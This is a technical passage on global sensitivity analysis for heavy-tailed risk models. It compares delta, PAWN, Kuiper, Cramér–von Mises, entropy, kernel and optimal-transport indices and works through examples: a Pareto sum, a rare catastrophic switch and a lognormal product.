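β_Ku = E[ max over y of (F(y|X_i) − F(y)) − min over y of (F(y|X_i) − F(y)) ]

Both lie between 0 and 1 and are zero only when the output is independent of the input. Like delta, they are also invariant to transformations such as taking logarithms of the losses, which moves the two curves sideways together without changing the vertical gaps between them.

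Plischke and Borgonovo (2020), in *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, proved that for continuous outputs

β_KS ≤ β_Ku ≤ δ

and that β_Ku is at most twice β_KS. The reason is easiest to see in terms of events. The gap at y is the change in the probability that the loss is at most y, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest change for any event of that form. The change for the event "the loss is between a and b" is the gap at b minus the gap at a, and the Kuiper distance is the largest such change. Delta is based on the total variation distance, which allows any event. Each class of events includes the previous one, so the maximum can only stay the same or grow.

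The event that gains the most probability is the set of losses where the conditional density is above the unconditional one. If the densities cross once, that set is everything on one side of the crossing, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Kuiper and total variation distances are all equal. If the densities cross twice, the set is an interval or everything outside an interval, so Kuiper and total variation are still equal but Kolmogorov–Smirnov is smaller. The averaged measures are equal only if the distances are equal at almost every value of the input.

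The two-uniform example has a single change of sign. Learning that X = 0 raises the cumulative distribution by 0.25 at every loss between 0.5 and 1 and by less elsewhere, while learning that X = 1 lowers it by the same amounts. In each case the largest gap is 0.25 and there is no gap in the other direction, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, the Kuiper measure and delta are all 0.25.

PAWN, which uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, differs from delta when an input changes the spread of the losses but not their centre. Suppose the loss is uniform between 1 and 3 if X = 0 and uniform between 0 and 4 if X = 1, with equal probability. Unconditionally, 12.5% of losses are below 1 and 12.5% are above 3. Learning that X = 0 rules out both groups, which lowers the cumulative distribution by 0.125 at a loss of 1 and raises it by 0.125 at a loss of 3. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest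 gap in either direction, while the Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in each direction. Learning that X = 1 produces gaps of the same size with opposite signs, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure is 0.125, and the Kuiper measure and delta are both 0.25. PAWN therefore gives this input half the score of one that shifts the losses and has the same delta.

The Kuiper measure can be smaller than delta even when every distribution involved has a single peak, which is the case where Plischke and Borgonovo suggest using it in place of delta because it needs no density. For example, a normal density and a Laplace density (two exponential curves back to back) with the same mean and variance each have one peak, but they cross four times because the Laplace density is higher in the centre and in both tails. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them is 0.062, the Kuiper distance is 0.124 and the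 total variation distance is 0.141. The Kuiper distance leaves out the 0.017 of extra probability in the Laplace tails, which an analyst of extreme losses would most want to keep.

Some very heavy-tailed models do meet the two-crossing condition. One of Plischke and Borgonovo's test cases is Y = 1/X_1 + X_2, where both inputs have Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that the mean does not exist. Y also has a Cauchy distribution, and still has one when either input is fixed. Two Cauchy densities cross at most twice, so the Kuiper measure equals delta, and both are 0.31 for X_1 and 0.46 for X_2.

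The measures also differ at the upper end of their scales. If X_i completely determines a continuous output, delta and the Kuiper measure are both 1, but the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure is only 0.75. Fixing the input then fixes the output at some percentile u of its original distribution. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is the larger of u and 1 − u, which averages 0.75 over all percentiles. A mean PAWN index of 0.7 is therefore close to the value for complete dependence and does not mean that 30% of the output is unexplained.

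### Averaging squared gaps

PAWN keeps only the largest gap and discards the rest of the curve. The Cramér–von Mises index, which *Sensitivity analysis based on Cramér von Mises distance* (2015) introduced, uses the gap at every output value. In the form given by *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), it is

C_i = (integral of E[(F(t|X_i) − F(t))²] dF(t)) / (integral of F(t)(1 − F(t)) dF(t))

The numerator squares the gap at each threshold t and averages the result over the values of the input and the distribution of the output. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take, which is 1/6 for a continuous output.

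The Cramér–von Mises index is a weighted average of first-order indices, one for each threshold t, with the most weight on thresholds near the median. The first-order index at t is computed for an output that is 1 if the loss is at most t and 0 otherwise. This output has variance F(t)(1 − F(t)), of which X_i explains E[(F(t|X_i) − F(t))²]. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) similarly interprets the Cramér–von Mises index as a variance-based index that emphasises the regions where the cumulative distribution changes quickly.

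Squaring makes small gaps count for very little. The two examples above show the effect:

| Effect of the input | First-order index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Kuiper | Delta | Cramér–von Mises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the losses (two-uniform example) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Widens the losses | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 |

The two inputs have the same delta, but their Cramér–von Mises indices differ by a factor of eight. This is because the second input produces small gaps between the conditional and unconditional cumulative distributions, and those gaps pass through zero in the middle of the distribution, where most of the losses are.

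The Cramér–von Mises index gives the tail even less weight. Thresholds among the worst 1% of losses can add at most 0.0003 to the index, because F(t)(1 − F(t)) is so small there. If an input affects only the size of losses already in the worst 1%, its delta cannot exceed 0.01 and its Cramér–von Mises index cannot exceed 0.0003. Either score would be hard to tell from zero in a simulation, even if the input determined whether a loss was a million or a billion.

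Because of the link to variance, methods for estimating variance-based indices also work for this index, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis* points out. *Sensitivity analysis in general metric spaces* (2020) mentions one that takes 4N model runs, and others need only the ranks of the inputs and outputs. The link also means that, unlike delta, the index splits into contributions from single inputs and from interactions that add up to 1 when the inputs are independent.

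But these interactions are not always present in the model itself. In a sum of two standard normal inputs, each input has a Cramér–von Mises index of 0.31, so the remaining 0.38 counts as interaction, although the model is additive. This interaction arises because whether the sum stays below a threshold depends on both inputs jointly.

### How much do PAWN results depend on the settings?

By September 2019, other publications had cited PAWN 94 times, mostly in environmental science. Puy and colleagues then asked how much its results depend on choices the analyst makes while calculating it. They varied four settings together:

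- the number of model runs, N, from 200 to 2,000
- the number of intervals, n, from 5 to 20
- the random subset of outputs used as the unconditional sample, with 1,000 possible seeds
- the summary of the gaps: mean, median or maximum

They drew thousands of combinations and computed the PAWN index of every input under each, for four test functions with skewed outputs. For comparison, they computed the total index in the same way, varying the number of runs and choosing among three published estimators.

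This gave a distribution of scores for each input. Puy and colleagues measured how far the distributions of two inputs overlapped, from 0% for no common values to 100% for identical distributions. The table shows some of the results. The coefficients of the Ishigami function here differ from those in the versions discussed earlier and leave X_2 with almost no influence. The other two functions are standard tests with 8 and 20 inputs.

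| Inputs compared | PAWN, maximum included | PAWN, mean or median only | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami: X_2 and X_3 | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Sobol' G: X_1 and X_2 | 11% | 4% | about 0% |
| Sobol' G: X_2 and X_3 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Morris: X_8 to X_10 (moderate effect) and X_11 to X_20 (no effect) | 18–25% | 1–8% | 0–5% |

The worst result was for inputs X_1 to X_6 of the Morris function, which act mainly through interactions. Their PAWN scores overlapped with those of the ten inert inputs by 75–95%, compared with at most 4% for the total index.

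Puy and colleagues also tested an "optimum" setting, with 2,500 to 4,000 runs, 15 to 20 intervals and the maximum excluded as a summary statistic. The overlap fell to zero for the Ishigami function but was still 35–90% for the six interacting Morris inputs.

Pianosi and Wagener used the fourth function, Y = X_1/X_2 with chi-squared inputs, in 2015 to argue that PAWN separates the two inputs better than variance-based indices do. The total indices overlapped by 55% and the PAWN indices by 29%, but Puy and colleagues point out that the true total indices are both 0.546, so an accurate estimator should not separate them. PAWN ranks X_1 first because its indices are the same on a log scale, where X_1 supplies about 59% of the variance. Neither result shows which input produces the largest outputs. The ratio is heavy-tailed, with a tail index of about 7, because X_2 can come close to zero. X_1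 has an exponential tail, so it could not produce a power law by itself.

### What the overlaps mean

Two inputs' PAWN index distributions can overlap even if their ranking never changes, because an analyst calculates every input's index with the same runs and number of intervals. For example, the inputs might score 0.20 and 0.25 under one combination of settings and 0.35 and 0.40 under another. Overlap is therefore not a probability of error, although Puy and colleagues describe an 11% overlap as PAWN mistaking one input for the other 11% of the time.

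Scores probably did move together this way. When Puy and colleagues excluded the maximum, the number of runs alone explained up to about 60% of the variance in the PAWN index, and the number of intervals about 20%. The choice between mean and median had almost no effect, and the random subset mattered mostly in combination with the other settings. Sampling noise would produce this pattern. Under their settings, the number of runs per interval could range from 10 (200 runs, 20 intervals) to 400 (2,000 runs, five intervals). An inert input would have a mean index of about a third in the first case and about 0.05 in the second.

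The comparison with the total index also has a weakness. Puy and colleagues' main plot omits estimates of the total index that fell outside its possible range of 0 to 1. They say such values are usually set to 0 or 1, but Venton and Wright advise against this because an impossible value means the sample is too small, and nobody can predict from it where the estimate will settle. On the other hand, Puy and colleagues put the total index at a disadvantage by mixing three estimators, although earlier work had already identified one of them as the best.

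None of this explains the Morris result. Even at the optimum setting, which leaves at least 125 runs in every interval, the six interacting inputs looked much like inert ones. An influential input can have a low PAWN index for three reasons.

PAWN fixes one input and lets all the others vary, so an effect that depends on the other inputs can average out. In the fractional-part example, each input has a total index of 1 and a delta of zero. By the ordering above, its PAWN index must also be zero, and more runs would not reveal its effect.

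Interactions also tend to change the spread of the output more than its centre, for example when one input multiplies another that averages zero. In such cases the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can be half the total variation distance, which makes the effect harder to distinguish from sampling noise. A true index of 0.05 is hard to detect when inert inputs have estimated indices of 0.08 or 0.11.

### The developers' reply and dummy inputs

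Pianosi and Wagener's team replied on the SAFE Toolbox website, not in a journal. They wrote that some of the paper's conclusions were strong and not completely supported by its experiments, that the developers had made this case when they reviewed the manuscript, and that the journal had accepted the paper without further revision. The website links to the review and to code for repeating the analysis. As Venton and Wright summarise the argument, the poor results came from combinations of settings that a user who understood the method would be unlikely to choose.

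The reply is convincing for the lower end of the ranges. Someone who follows the 2018 guidance and checks the effect of changing the number of intervals would not trust a cumulative distribution drawn from ten runs. The reply is less convincing for the optimum setting, where the remaining failures are mostly due to what PAWN measures. Puy and colleagues do not recommend abandoning PAWN, and they think moment-independent measures have a role when outputs have long tails. SAFE Toolbox notes that users can restrict PAWN to extreme outputs.

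Venton and Wright tested the Ishigami and Sobol' G functions with 20, 50 and 100 intervals. They warn against treating the minimum and maximum gaps as a confidence interval around the median. The minimum, median and maximum are different indices, and the distance between them does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. Adding intervals widens it, because more gaps give more chances of an extreme one. In their tests, the minimum and maximum converged faster with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each input's range, than with a quasi-random sequence.

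They also recommend adding a dummy input, a variable that the model never uses. Its true index is zero, so its estimated index shows how large the error is likely to be. With the 2018 version of PAWN, this requires no extra model runs. The analyst adds a column of random numbers to the existing table of runs and calculates its index like any other. A single dummy's score depends partly on chance, so it is better to add 20 and treat an input as detected only if it scores above nearly all of them. Pianosi and Wagener proposed the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a similar purpose, finding inputs that do not matter.

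Bootstrap intervals estimate how much an index would vary with another sample of the same size. The analyst draws N runs with replacement from the existing N, recalculates the index, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the intervals of two inputs are far apart, their ranking is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. An interval above zero does not show that an input matters, because every resampled gap is positive, even for an inert input. The analyst therefore has to compare the interval with the dummies. The bootstrap also keeps the number of conditioning intervals n fixed, so the analyst has to vary n separately.

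Comparison with a dummy input can show that an index is too small to distinguish from noise, but not that the input has no effect on the output. Both inputs in the fractional-part example would have indices no higher than those of the dummies. As with delta, the analyst should check the total index before dropping an input, at least when the variance is finite.

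## Measures based on entropy, kernels and transport distances

Delta and the mean version of PAWN follow the same recipe. The analyst fixes an input, measures how far the output distribution moves, and averages that distance over the values the input might take. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke (2016), in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Estimation*, treat this recipe as the common form of many sensitivity measures:

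ξ_i = E[ζ(P_Y, P_Y|X_i)]

P_Y is the distribution of the output, P_Y|X_i is its distribution given the input, and ζ is any measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. If ζ is half the area between the densities, ξ_i is delta. The first-order index comes from a different choice:

ζ = (E[Y|X_i] − E[Y])² / V(Y)

The squared differences in the numerator average to V(E[Y|X_i]), which gives S_i. So the first-order index also compares distributions, but only by their means.

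More than one ζ can give the same index. The drop in variance, V(Y) − V(Y|X_i = x), also averages to V(E[Y|X_i]), but it can be negative at individual values of x, as in the earlier example where learning an input raised the variance. *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a conference paper by the same three authors, therefore does not count it as a distance.

For heavy-tailed losses, four properties of ζ matter: whether a score of zero implies independence, whether taking logarithms of the losses changes the score, whether the losses must have finite moments, and whether the score depends on the size of a loss or only on its probability.

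### Mutual information and other divergences

Mutual information uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as ζ:

I = E[ integral of f(y|X_i) · ln( f(y|X_i) / f(y) ) dy ]

Entropy, minus the integral of f(y) ln f(y), measures the uncertainty in an output with density f. Mutual information is how much the output's entropy falls on average when the analyst learns the input. It equals the average of an integral that compares the output's density when the input is fixed with its density when the input varies. Park and Ahn's 1994 measure swaps these two densities. Unlike that measure, mutual information still works when fixing an input makes some outputs impossible, because those outputs add nothing to the integral.

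In the two-uniform example, learning that X = 0 doubles the density over half of the remaining range and leaves it unchanged over the other half, so I = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Mutual information has no upper limit, and for the other input, U, it is infinite because fixing U leaves only two possible losses. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, Krzykacz-Hausmann proposed in 2001 dividing mutual information by the output's entropy. But the entropy of a continuous output depends on its units and can be zero or negative. For example, a loss that is uniform between 0 and 1 million has zero entropy when measured in millions.

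Delta and mutual information both belong to a family called f-divergences, which compare two densities through their ratio. The copula density c(u, v) from the discussion of delta shows what they have in common:

- delta = ½ × (double integral of |c − 1|)
- mutual information = double integral of c ln c
- squared-loss mutual information = double integral of (c − 1)²

All three measures depend only on the percentiles of the input and output, so they are transformation-invariant and do not require finite moments. Each is zero only when the input and output are independent.

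Moment-independent measures can treat rare events very differently. Suppose a trigger T occurs with probability 0.001, and the loss is uniform between 1,000 and 1,001 if T occurs and between 0 and 1 otherwise. T has a delta of 0.002 and mutual information of 0.008, but its squared-loss mutual information is 1, the same as if a fair coin decided between the two ranges. T and the large losses occur together 1,000 times as often as they would if they were independent, and squared-loss mutual information squares that ratio, which offsets their rarity.

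So an invariant measure can give weight to rare events. But all three scores would stay the same if the trigger led to losses between 2 and 3. The squared version is also hard to estimate, because the trigger would occur in only about ten of 10,000 runs.

### Kernels and distance correlation

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares pairs of model runs. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. Let k be a kernel for the input and l one for the output, and let one, two and no primes mark three independent runs:

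HSIC = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] · E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y″)]

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares the joint distribution of the input and output with what it would be if they were independent, so in general it is not an average of distances over the input. If they are independent, its terms cancel and HSIC is zero. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* scales HSIC to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the square root of the product of the input's HSIC with itself and the output's HSIC with itself, then taking the square root of the result.

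Whether zero implies independence depends on the kernels. It does for "universal" kernels, which are flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. If the kernels simply multiply the two values, HSIC is the squared covariance, which can be zero for dependent variables. The usual universal choice is the Gaussian kernel:

l(y, y′) = exp( −(y − y′)² / (2h²) )

This kernel never exceeds 1, so HSIC exists however heavy the tail is. But two losses more than a few widths h apart have a similarity of almost zero, and moving them further apart barely changes it. With h = 1, the trigger's score is 0.14 if its losses start at 2, and 0.16 if they start at 10, 1,000 or a million. A larger h would distinguish between larger losses but make ordinary losses look nearly identical. Taking logarithms of the output also changes the score, because h is in the output's units.

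Distance correlation (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, 2007) replaces the two kernels in the formula with the distances |X − X′| and |Y − Y′|, and is still zero only under independence. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that distance covariance, the unnormalised version, is HSIC with a particular kernel. Plischke and Borgonovo caution that the two are not equivalent when HSIC uses the more common Gaussian kernel.

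Plain distances grow without limit. The trigger's distance correlation is 0.13 if its losses start at 2 and 0.997 if they start at 1,000. Taking logarithms of the losses changes the distance correlation, but converting them to another currency does not.

Distance correlation also needs the input and output to have finite means. If an input has an infinite mean, the analyst can simply replace its values with their ranks. For the output, Székely and colleagues suggest raising the distances to a power α below 1, chosen so that the moment of order α is finite. If no such power exists, they suggest transforming the variables into bounded ones. A loss with a tail index of 0.6 would allow α = 0.5, but a distance between losses that is a million times larger would then count only a thousand times as much.

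Distance correlation does not detect every interaction, although *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* suggested that it could. In the fractional-part example, both distance correlations are zero even though both total indices are 1. The paper based its suggestion on the Ishigami function, for which distance correlations calculated from 200 runs, with the calculation repeated 100 times, were close to the total indices.

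### Choosing a distance by how a forecast is scored

Kernels and distances lead to another measure that does have the common form:

E[ integral of (F(y|X_i) − F(y))² dy ]

One measure of an input's influence takes the squared gap between the distribution function of the loss and the same function with that input fixed, integrates it over all loss values, and averages the result over the input. This equals half the energy distance between the two distributions, averaged over the input. Because the integral is over loss values, a gap that extends from 1 to 1,000 counts for far more than one of the same height from 1 to 2. The Cramér–von Mises index uses the same squared gap but averages it over the distribution of the loss.

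Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, base the choice of sensitivity measure on how the analyst's forecast would be scored once the outcome is known. An input's importance can then be measured by how much learning its value improves the expected score. If the forecast is a single number and the penalty is the squared error, this improvement is V(E[Y|X_i]). If the forecast is a density and the score is its logarithm at the outcome, the improvement is mutual information. The energy-distance measure corresponds to the continuous ranked probability score, which is commonly used to score forecasts of a whole distribution.

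In their example, the time until a critical event has an exponential distribution whose rate is 0.05 plus two uncertain contributions, X_1 and X_2. The variance-based measure is 19% higher for X_2 than for X_1, but the energy-distance measure is about 12% lower. They argue that an analyst who reports a distribution should use the energy-distance ranking, because the variance-based measure only measures how much a forecast of the mean would improve. They know of no scoring rule that always leads to delta, and suspect that none exists.

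### Optimal transport

Optimal transport measures the gap between two distributions as the minimum total cost of turning one into the other, where k(y, y′) is the cost of moving a unit of probability from a loss of y to a loss of y′. If k(y, y′) = |y − y′|, this is the first Wasserstein distance. For a single output, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

If one loss is always 1, and another is 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,000 with probability 0.001, the total variation distance between their distributions is 0.001, because no event's probability differs by more than that. The first Wasserstein distance is 0.001 × 999, or about 1. If the larger loss is a million instead, the total variation distance is still 0.001, but the first Wasserstein distance is about 1,000. The integrated squared gap from the previous section also grows with the size of the loss,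 but it squares the probability, so for a loss of 1,000 it is only about 0.001.

Wiesel (2021), in *Measuring association with Wasserstein distances*, averaged the first Wasserstein distance over the input and divided by the expected distance between two independent outputs. Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Via Optimal Transport*, extended this to other costs:

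ι_i = E[K(P_Y, P_Y|X_i)] / E[k(Y, Y′)]

K is the minimum cost of any transport plan. If the cost function is continuous and is zero only between equal losses, the index is provably 0 exactly when the input and output are independent, and 1 exactly when the input determines the output.

Delta is also a transport measure. Its cost is 1 for every move, however short or long. This cost is not continuous, which is why U could have a delta of 1 without determining the loss. Using |y − y′|^p as the cost gives a range of measures between delta and the squared distance:

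| Power p | Cost of moving 0.001 from 1 to 1,000 | Tail index needed for the index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (delta) | 0.001 | any |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | above 0.5 |
| 1 (first Wasserstein) | 1.0 | above 1 |
| 2 (squared) | 998 | above 2 |

A higher power gives more weight to the size of a loss but can be used for fewer heavy-tailed losses. Hanson's tail indices for deaths in floods and terrorist attacks, 1.35 and 1.4, are high enough for the first Wasserstein distance but not the squared version. His estimate for wars, 0.41, is too low for any power in the table except zero, unless the analyst caps the loss.

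Sometimes only the denominator of a normalized Wasserstein index is infinite. For example, if a bounded input is added to an independent Pareto loss with a tail index of 0.6, fixing the input moves each loss by no more than the input's range. The average first Wasserstein distance is therefore finite, and the analyst can still use it without normalization to compare inputs.

The squared version is closely related to variance. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in their guide to the *gsaot* software package, split it into parts for changes in the mean, changes in the spread, and any remaining changes in shape. For a single output, the denominator is 2V(Y), and the first part is half the first-order index. The earlier input that widened the losses without moving their centre has a first-order index of zero but a squared transport index of 0.0625, of which 0.051 comes from the change in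 standard deviation and 0.011 from the change in shape. Chun, Han and Tak's measure from 2000 used the same distance between quantiles, without averaging over the input.

Some software uses a faster "entropic" version of the transport index, which adds a penalty to the transport cost. The penalty gives an input that has no effect a score above zero, and as its weight grows, every input's score approaches 1. In a test by Borgonovo and colleagues with two outputs, the three inputs had ordinary transport indices of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.12, but entropic indices of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.89 with a penalty weight of 10.

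### What each measure registers

The last two columns of this table give the trigger's score when its losses start at 2 and when they start at 1,000. The trigger has the same probability in both cases.

| Measure | Zero implies independence | Unchanged by logarithms | Moments needed | Score, losses from 2 | Score, losses from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | no | no | variance | 0.05 | 1.00 |
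| Delta | yes | yes | none | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Mutual information | yes | yes | none | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Squared-loss mutual information | yes | yes | none | 1 | 1 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel, h = 1 | yes | no | none | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Distance correlation | yes | no | mean | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Transport, first Wasserstein | yes | no | mean | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Transport, squared | yes | no | variance | 0.04 | 1.00 |

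The main difference between these measures is whether they are invariant under monotonic transformations of the loss, such as taking logarithms. An invariant measure does not change when a loss of 2 becomes 1,000, as long as the losses stay in the same order. Transport distances with ground distance |y − y′| are in units of loss, so they depend on its size, but they require a finite mean. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is also not invariant and does not require a finite mean, but it is insensitive to how far apart losses are once they differ by more than a few kernel widths.

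Just as delta reflects the largest change in the probability of any event, the first Wasserstein distance is the largest change in the expected value of any payment that rises or falls by at most one dollar for each extra dollar of loss. An insurance policy that covers losses above a deductible makes such a payment. If learning an input moves the loss distribution by a first Wasserstein distance of 1 million dollars, the policy's expected payout changes by at most 1 million dollars, whatever the deductible.

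A large transport distance can arise outside the tail. Moving a probability of 0.5 by 2 units adds as much to the distance as moving a probability of 0.001 by 1,000 units. An input that often shifts ordinary losses slightly can therefore score as high as one that occasionally causes an extreme loss.

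## When variance, whole-distribution and tail rankings disagree

An analyst can test a sensitivity measure on a small model in which the source of the extreme losses is obvious. Model A adds a normal input to a Pareto input, model B contains a rare switch, and model C multiplies three lognormal inputs. In model A, variance and delta both rank the wrong input first. In model B, the total index is right but delta is badly wrong. In model C, the measures rank the inputs in the same order but differ greatly in how much importance they assign to each.

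### Model A: a small input with a heavy tail

Let Y = X + P, where X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and P is an independent Pareto variable with minimum 1 and tail index 2.5. P is usually small, with half its values below 1.32 and 99% below 6.3.

The Pareto input P has a variance of 2.5/(1.5² × 0.5) = 2.22, and the normal input X has a variance of 25. The first-order index is therefore 2.22/27.22, or about 0.08, for P and 0.92 for X. The total indices equal the first-order indices because the model is a sum. Delta ranks the inputs in the same order, at about 0.05 for P and 0.83 for X. Learning P usually shifts the loss by less than one unit, which is small compared with X's standard deviation of 5. With enough runs, the mean PAWN index cannot exceed delta, so it is also at most about 0.05 for P.

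Yet the Pareto input causes almost every loss above 30. The probability of such a loss is about 0.00023, or 1 in 4,300. Fixing the normal input at zero would reduce it only to 0.00020. Fixing the Pareto input at its mean would reduce it to about seven in a billion. In more than 99% of losses above 30, the Pareto input supplies over half of the total.

Which input matters more depends on the threshold. The normal input has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10 by itself, compared with 0.3% for the Pareto input. The chances are equal at a threshold of about 15, and above that the Pareto input is more likely to exceed the threshold. An analyst concerned with losses above 10 should study the normal input, as both rankings suggest.

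*Global Sensitivity Analysis* warns that the first-order and total indices measure fluctuations around the mean and become less appropriate when the analyst cares about the tail. In model A they are also very sensitive to the tail index. Lowering the tail index from 2.5 to 2.1 raises the Pareto input's share of the variance from 8% to 41%, and at 2.05 the share is 60%. The input's delta stays below 0.1 throughout. The Pareto input ranks first by variance only if its tail index is between 2 and about 2.07, and no estimate in the disaster literature is nearly that precise.

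When the tail index is 2 or less, the output variance is infinite and the variance-based indices are undefined. Learning the Pareto input P would still reduce the variance to 25, so in a loose sense P accounts for all of it.

### One large jump

The Pareto input dominates in model A because of the principle of one large jump, a general property of heavy-tailed sums. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) observes that mathematicians disagree on the principle's exact definition but share the same idea, that a sum is most likely to be large because one of its terms is large.

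Hazra (2011), in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, gives a short proof for two independent, non-negative inputs with the same power-law tail. The sum certainly exceeds t if either input does, so the probability that either input exceeds t is a lower limit. For an upper limit, suppose the sum exceeds t but neither input exceeds 0.9t. Then both inputs must exceed 0.1t. The chance of this is a product of two small probabilities, so it falls like t^(−2a), while the chance that one input exceeds 0.9t falls like t^(−a). For large t, the case with two fairly large inputs is negligible. Replacing 0.9 by a fraction closer to 1 brings the two limits together, and

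P(X_1 + X_2 > t) ≈ 2P(X_1 > t)

If two independent Pareto inputs have minimum 1 and tail index 2.5, the chance that one of them exceeds 10,000 is about 2 in 10 billion. The chance that both exceed 1,000 is 1 in 10^15, which is 200,000 times smaller. By contrast, when the sum of two independent standard normal inputs is very large, each typically supplies about half.

Hazra notes that if the inputs have different tail indices, the one with the heavier tail determines the tail of the sum. In model A, P(Y > 30) is 1.15 times P(P > 30), and the ratio falls to 1.01 at a threshold of 100. The variance of the normal input has almost no effect that far into the tail.

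When inputs have equally heavy tails, each causes a share of the extreme losses proportional to its tail probability. *The principle of a single big jump* includes a version of this result. Suppose two Pareto inputs both have a tail index of 1.5, but one has a minimum of 1 and the other a minimum of 4. Their tail probabilities differ by a factor of 4^1.5 = 8, so the input with the larger minimum causes about eight out of nine extreme losses. This calculation works even though both variances are infinite.

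The principle also holds for sums of lognormal inputs, which have no tail index. But it applies only when the inputs are added, and many risk models multiply them.

### Model B: a rare switch

Let Y = Z + B·S, where Z, B and S are independent. Z is standard normal and represents ordinary losses and gains. B equals 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. S is the severity of the loss when B = 1, and it is lognormal with median 1,000 and log standard deviation 1.

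Z has very little effect on catastrophic losses. Its value is between −4 and 4 in almost every run, while a typical catastrophe costs 1,000. The expected catastrophic loss above a threshold of 100 is about 1.65. Doubling the median severity would roughly double that figure, while raising Z by one unit would add about 0.001.

The variance calculation needs only the mean of S, which is 1,000·e^0.5 or about 1,649, and the mean of S², which is 1,000,000·e² or about 7.39 million. Writing p for 0.001,

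V(Y) = 1 + p·E[S²] − p²·E[S]² = 1 + 7,389 − 3 = 7,387

Z contributes 1 to this variance, a share of 0.00014. Learning the severity S reduces the variance by p²·V(S) = 4.67 on average, so S has a first-order index of 0.0006. If the analyst knew every input except the severity, the expected remaining variance would be p·V(S) = 4,671, so S has a total index of 0.63. The switch has a first-order index of 0.37 and a total index of 0.999.

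The total index shows that both the switch and the severity matter. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would notice the switch but might drop the severity from further study.

Delta reverses the ranking, with values of 0.999 for Z, 0.002 for the switch and 0.001 for the severity. Z scores high because the loss equals Z in 999 runs out of 1,000, so learning Z concentrates nearly all of the loss's probability on one value.

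Part of that score comes from the model's simplicity. If ordinary losses were the sum of two equally variable normal inputs, neither input alone would determine them, and each would have a delta of about 0.31, still 300 times the severity's delta.

### Why the severity cannot score more than p

The low score follows from a limit that applies to any model with a rare branch. Suppose an input X affects the loss only in a branch that occurs with probability p, and that X is independent of whether the branch occurs. For any event E, such as "the loss is above a million",

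P(E | X = x) = (1 − p)·P(E | no branch) + p·P(E | branch, X = x)

P(E) = (1 − p)·P(E | no branch) + p·P(E | branch)

Outside the branch, X has no effect, so the leading terms are identical and cancel when the analyst subtracts one line from the other:

P(E | X = x) − P(E) = p·[P(E | branch, X = x) − P(E | branch)]

The bracketed term is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Learning X can therefore change the probability of any event by at most p. The total variation distance is the largest such change, so it is at most p for every x, and its average, delta, is also at most p.

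The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance never exceeds the total variation distance, so it is at most p for every x. PAWN is therefore also at most p, whether the analyst takes the mean, median or maximum over the values of X.

The severity's limit of 0.001 does not depend on the size of the loss, so it would be the same if the median severity were a billion.

The calculation also shows that X's delta in the whole model is exactly p times the delta it would have if the branch were certain to occur. In model B, severity almost completely determines the loss once the switch is on, so its delta inside the branch is about 0.997. Multiplying by p = 0.001 reduces this to about 0.001. An analyst who knows about the branch can undo the dilution by analysing the branch separately, and some tail measures are based on this idea.

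If X also affects whether the branch occurs, a similar argument shows that delta is at most 2p. The switch's delta is close to this limit, at 2p(1 − p), or 0.001998. So when catastrophes are rare, even the input that determines whether one happens has a low delta.

First-order indices have a limit of the same kind. Under the conditions of the proof, and with independent inputs, the first-order index of X is at most p times its total index. Learning X shifts the expected loss by p times its effect inside the branch, and the first-order index squares that shift, which gives a factor of p². The total index averages a variance that is present with probability p, which gives a single factor of p. In model B, the first-order index is exactly 0.001 times the total index. The total index has no such limit, and neither do transport distances whose cost grows with the size of the loss.

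Scores this low are also almost impossible to measure. The mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure for the severity is about 0.00075. With 1,000 runs, sampling noise gives an inert input a PAWN index of about 0.08, and this noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. Reducing the noise to 0.00075 would take more than ten million runs.

### Model C: three lognormal factors

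Let Y be the product of three independent lognormal inputs with log standard deviations 2, 1.5 and 1. Their log variances are 4, 2.25 and 1, which add up to 7.25. For a product of this kind, the first-order index of an input with log variance v is

S_i = (e^v − 1) / (e^7.25 − 1)

The three first-order indices are 0.038, 0.006 and 0.001. They add up to only 0.045, so learning any one input barely reduces the expected variance. The total indices are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.63.

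The contrast comes from the difference between learning an input and controlling it. Fixing the most uncertain input at its mean would reduce the variance of the product by 98%. Learning its value would reduce the variance by only 3.8% on average, because the value may turn out to be very large, in which case the variance rises enormously. For a product of independent inputs, the total index always equals the reduction from fixing an input at its mean.

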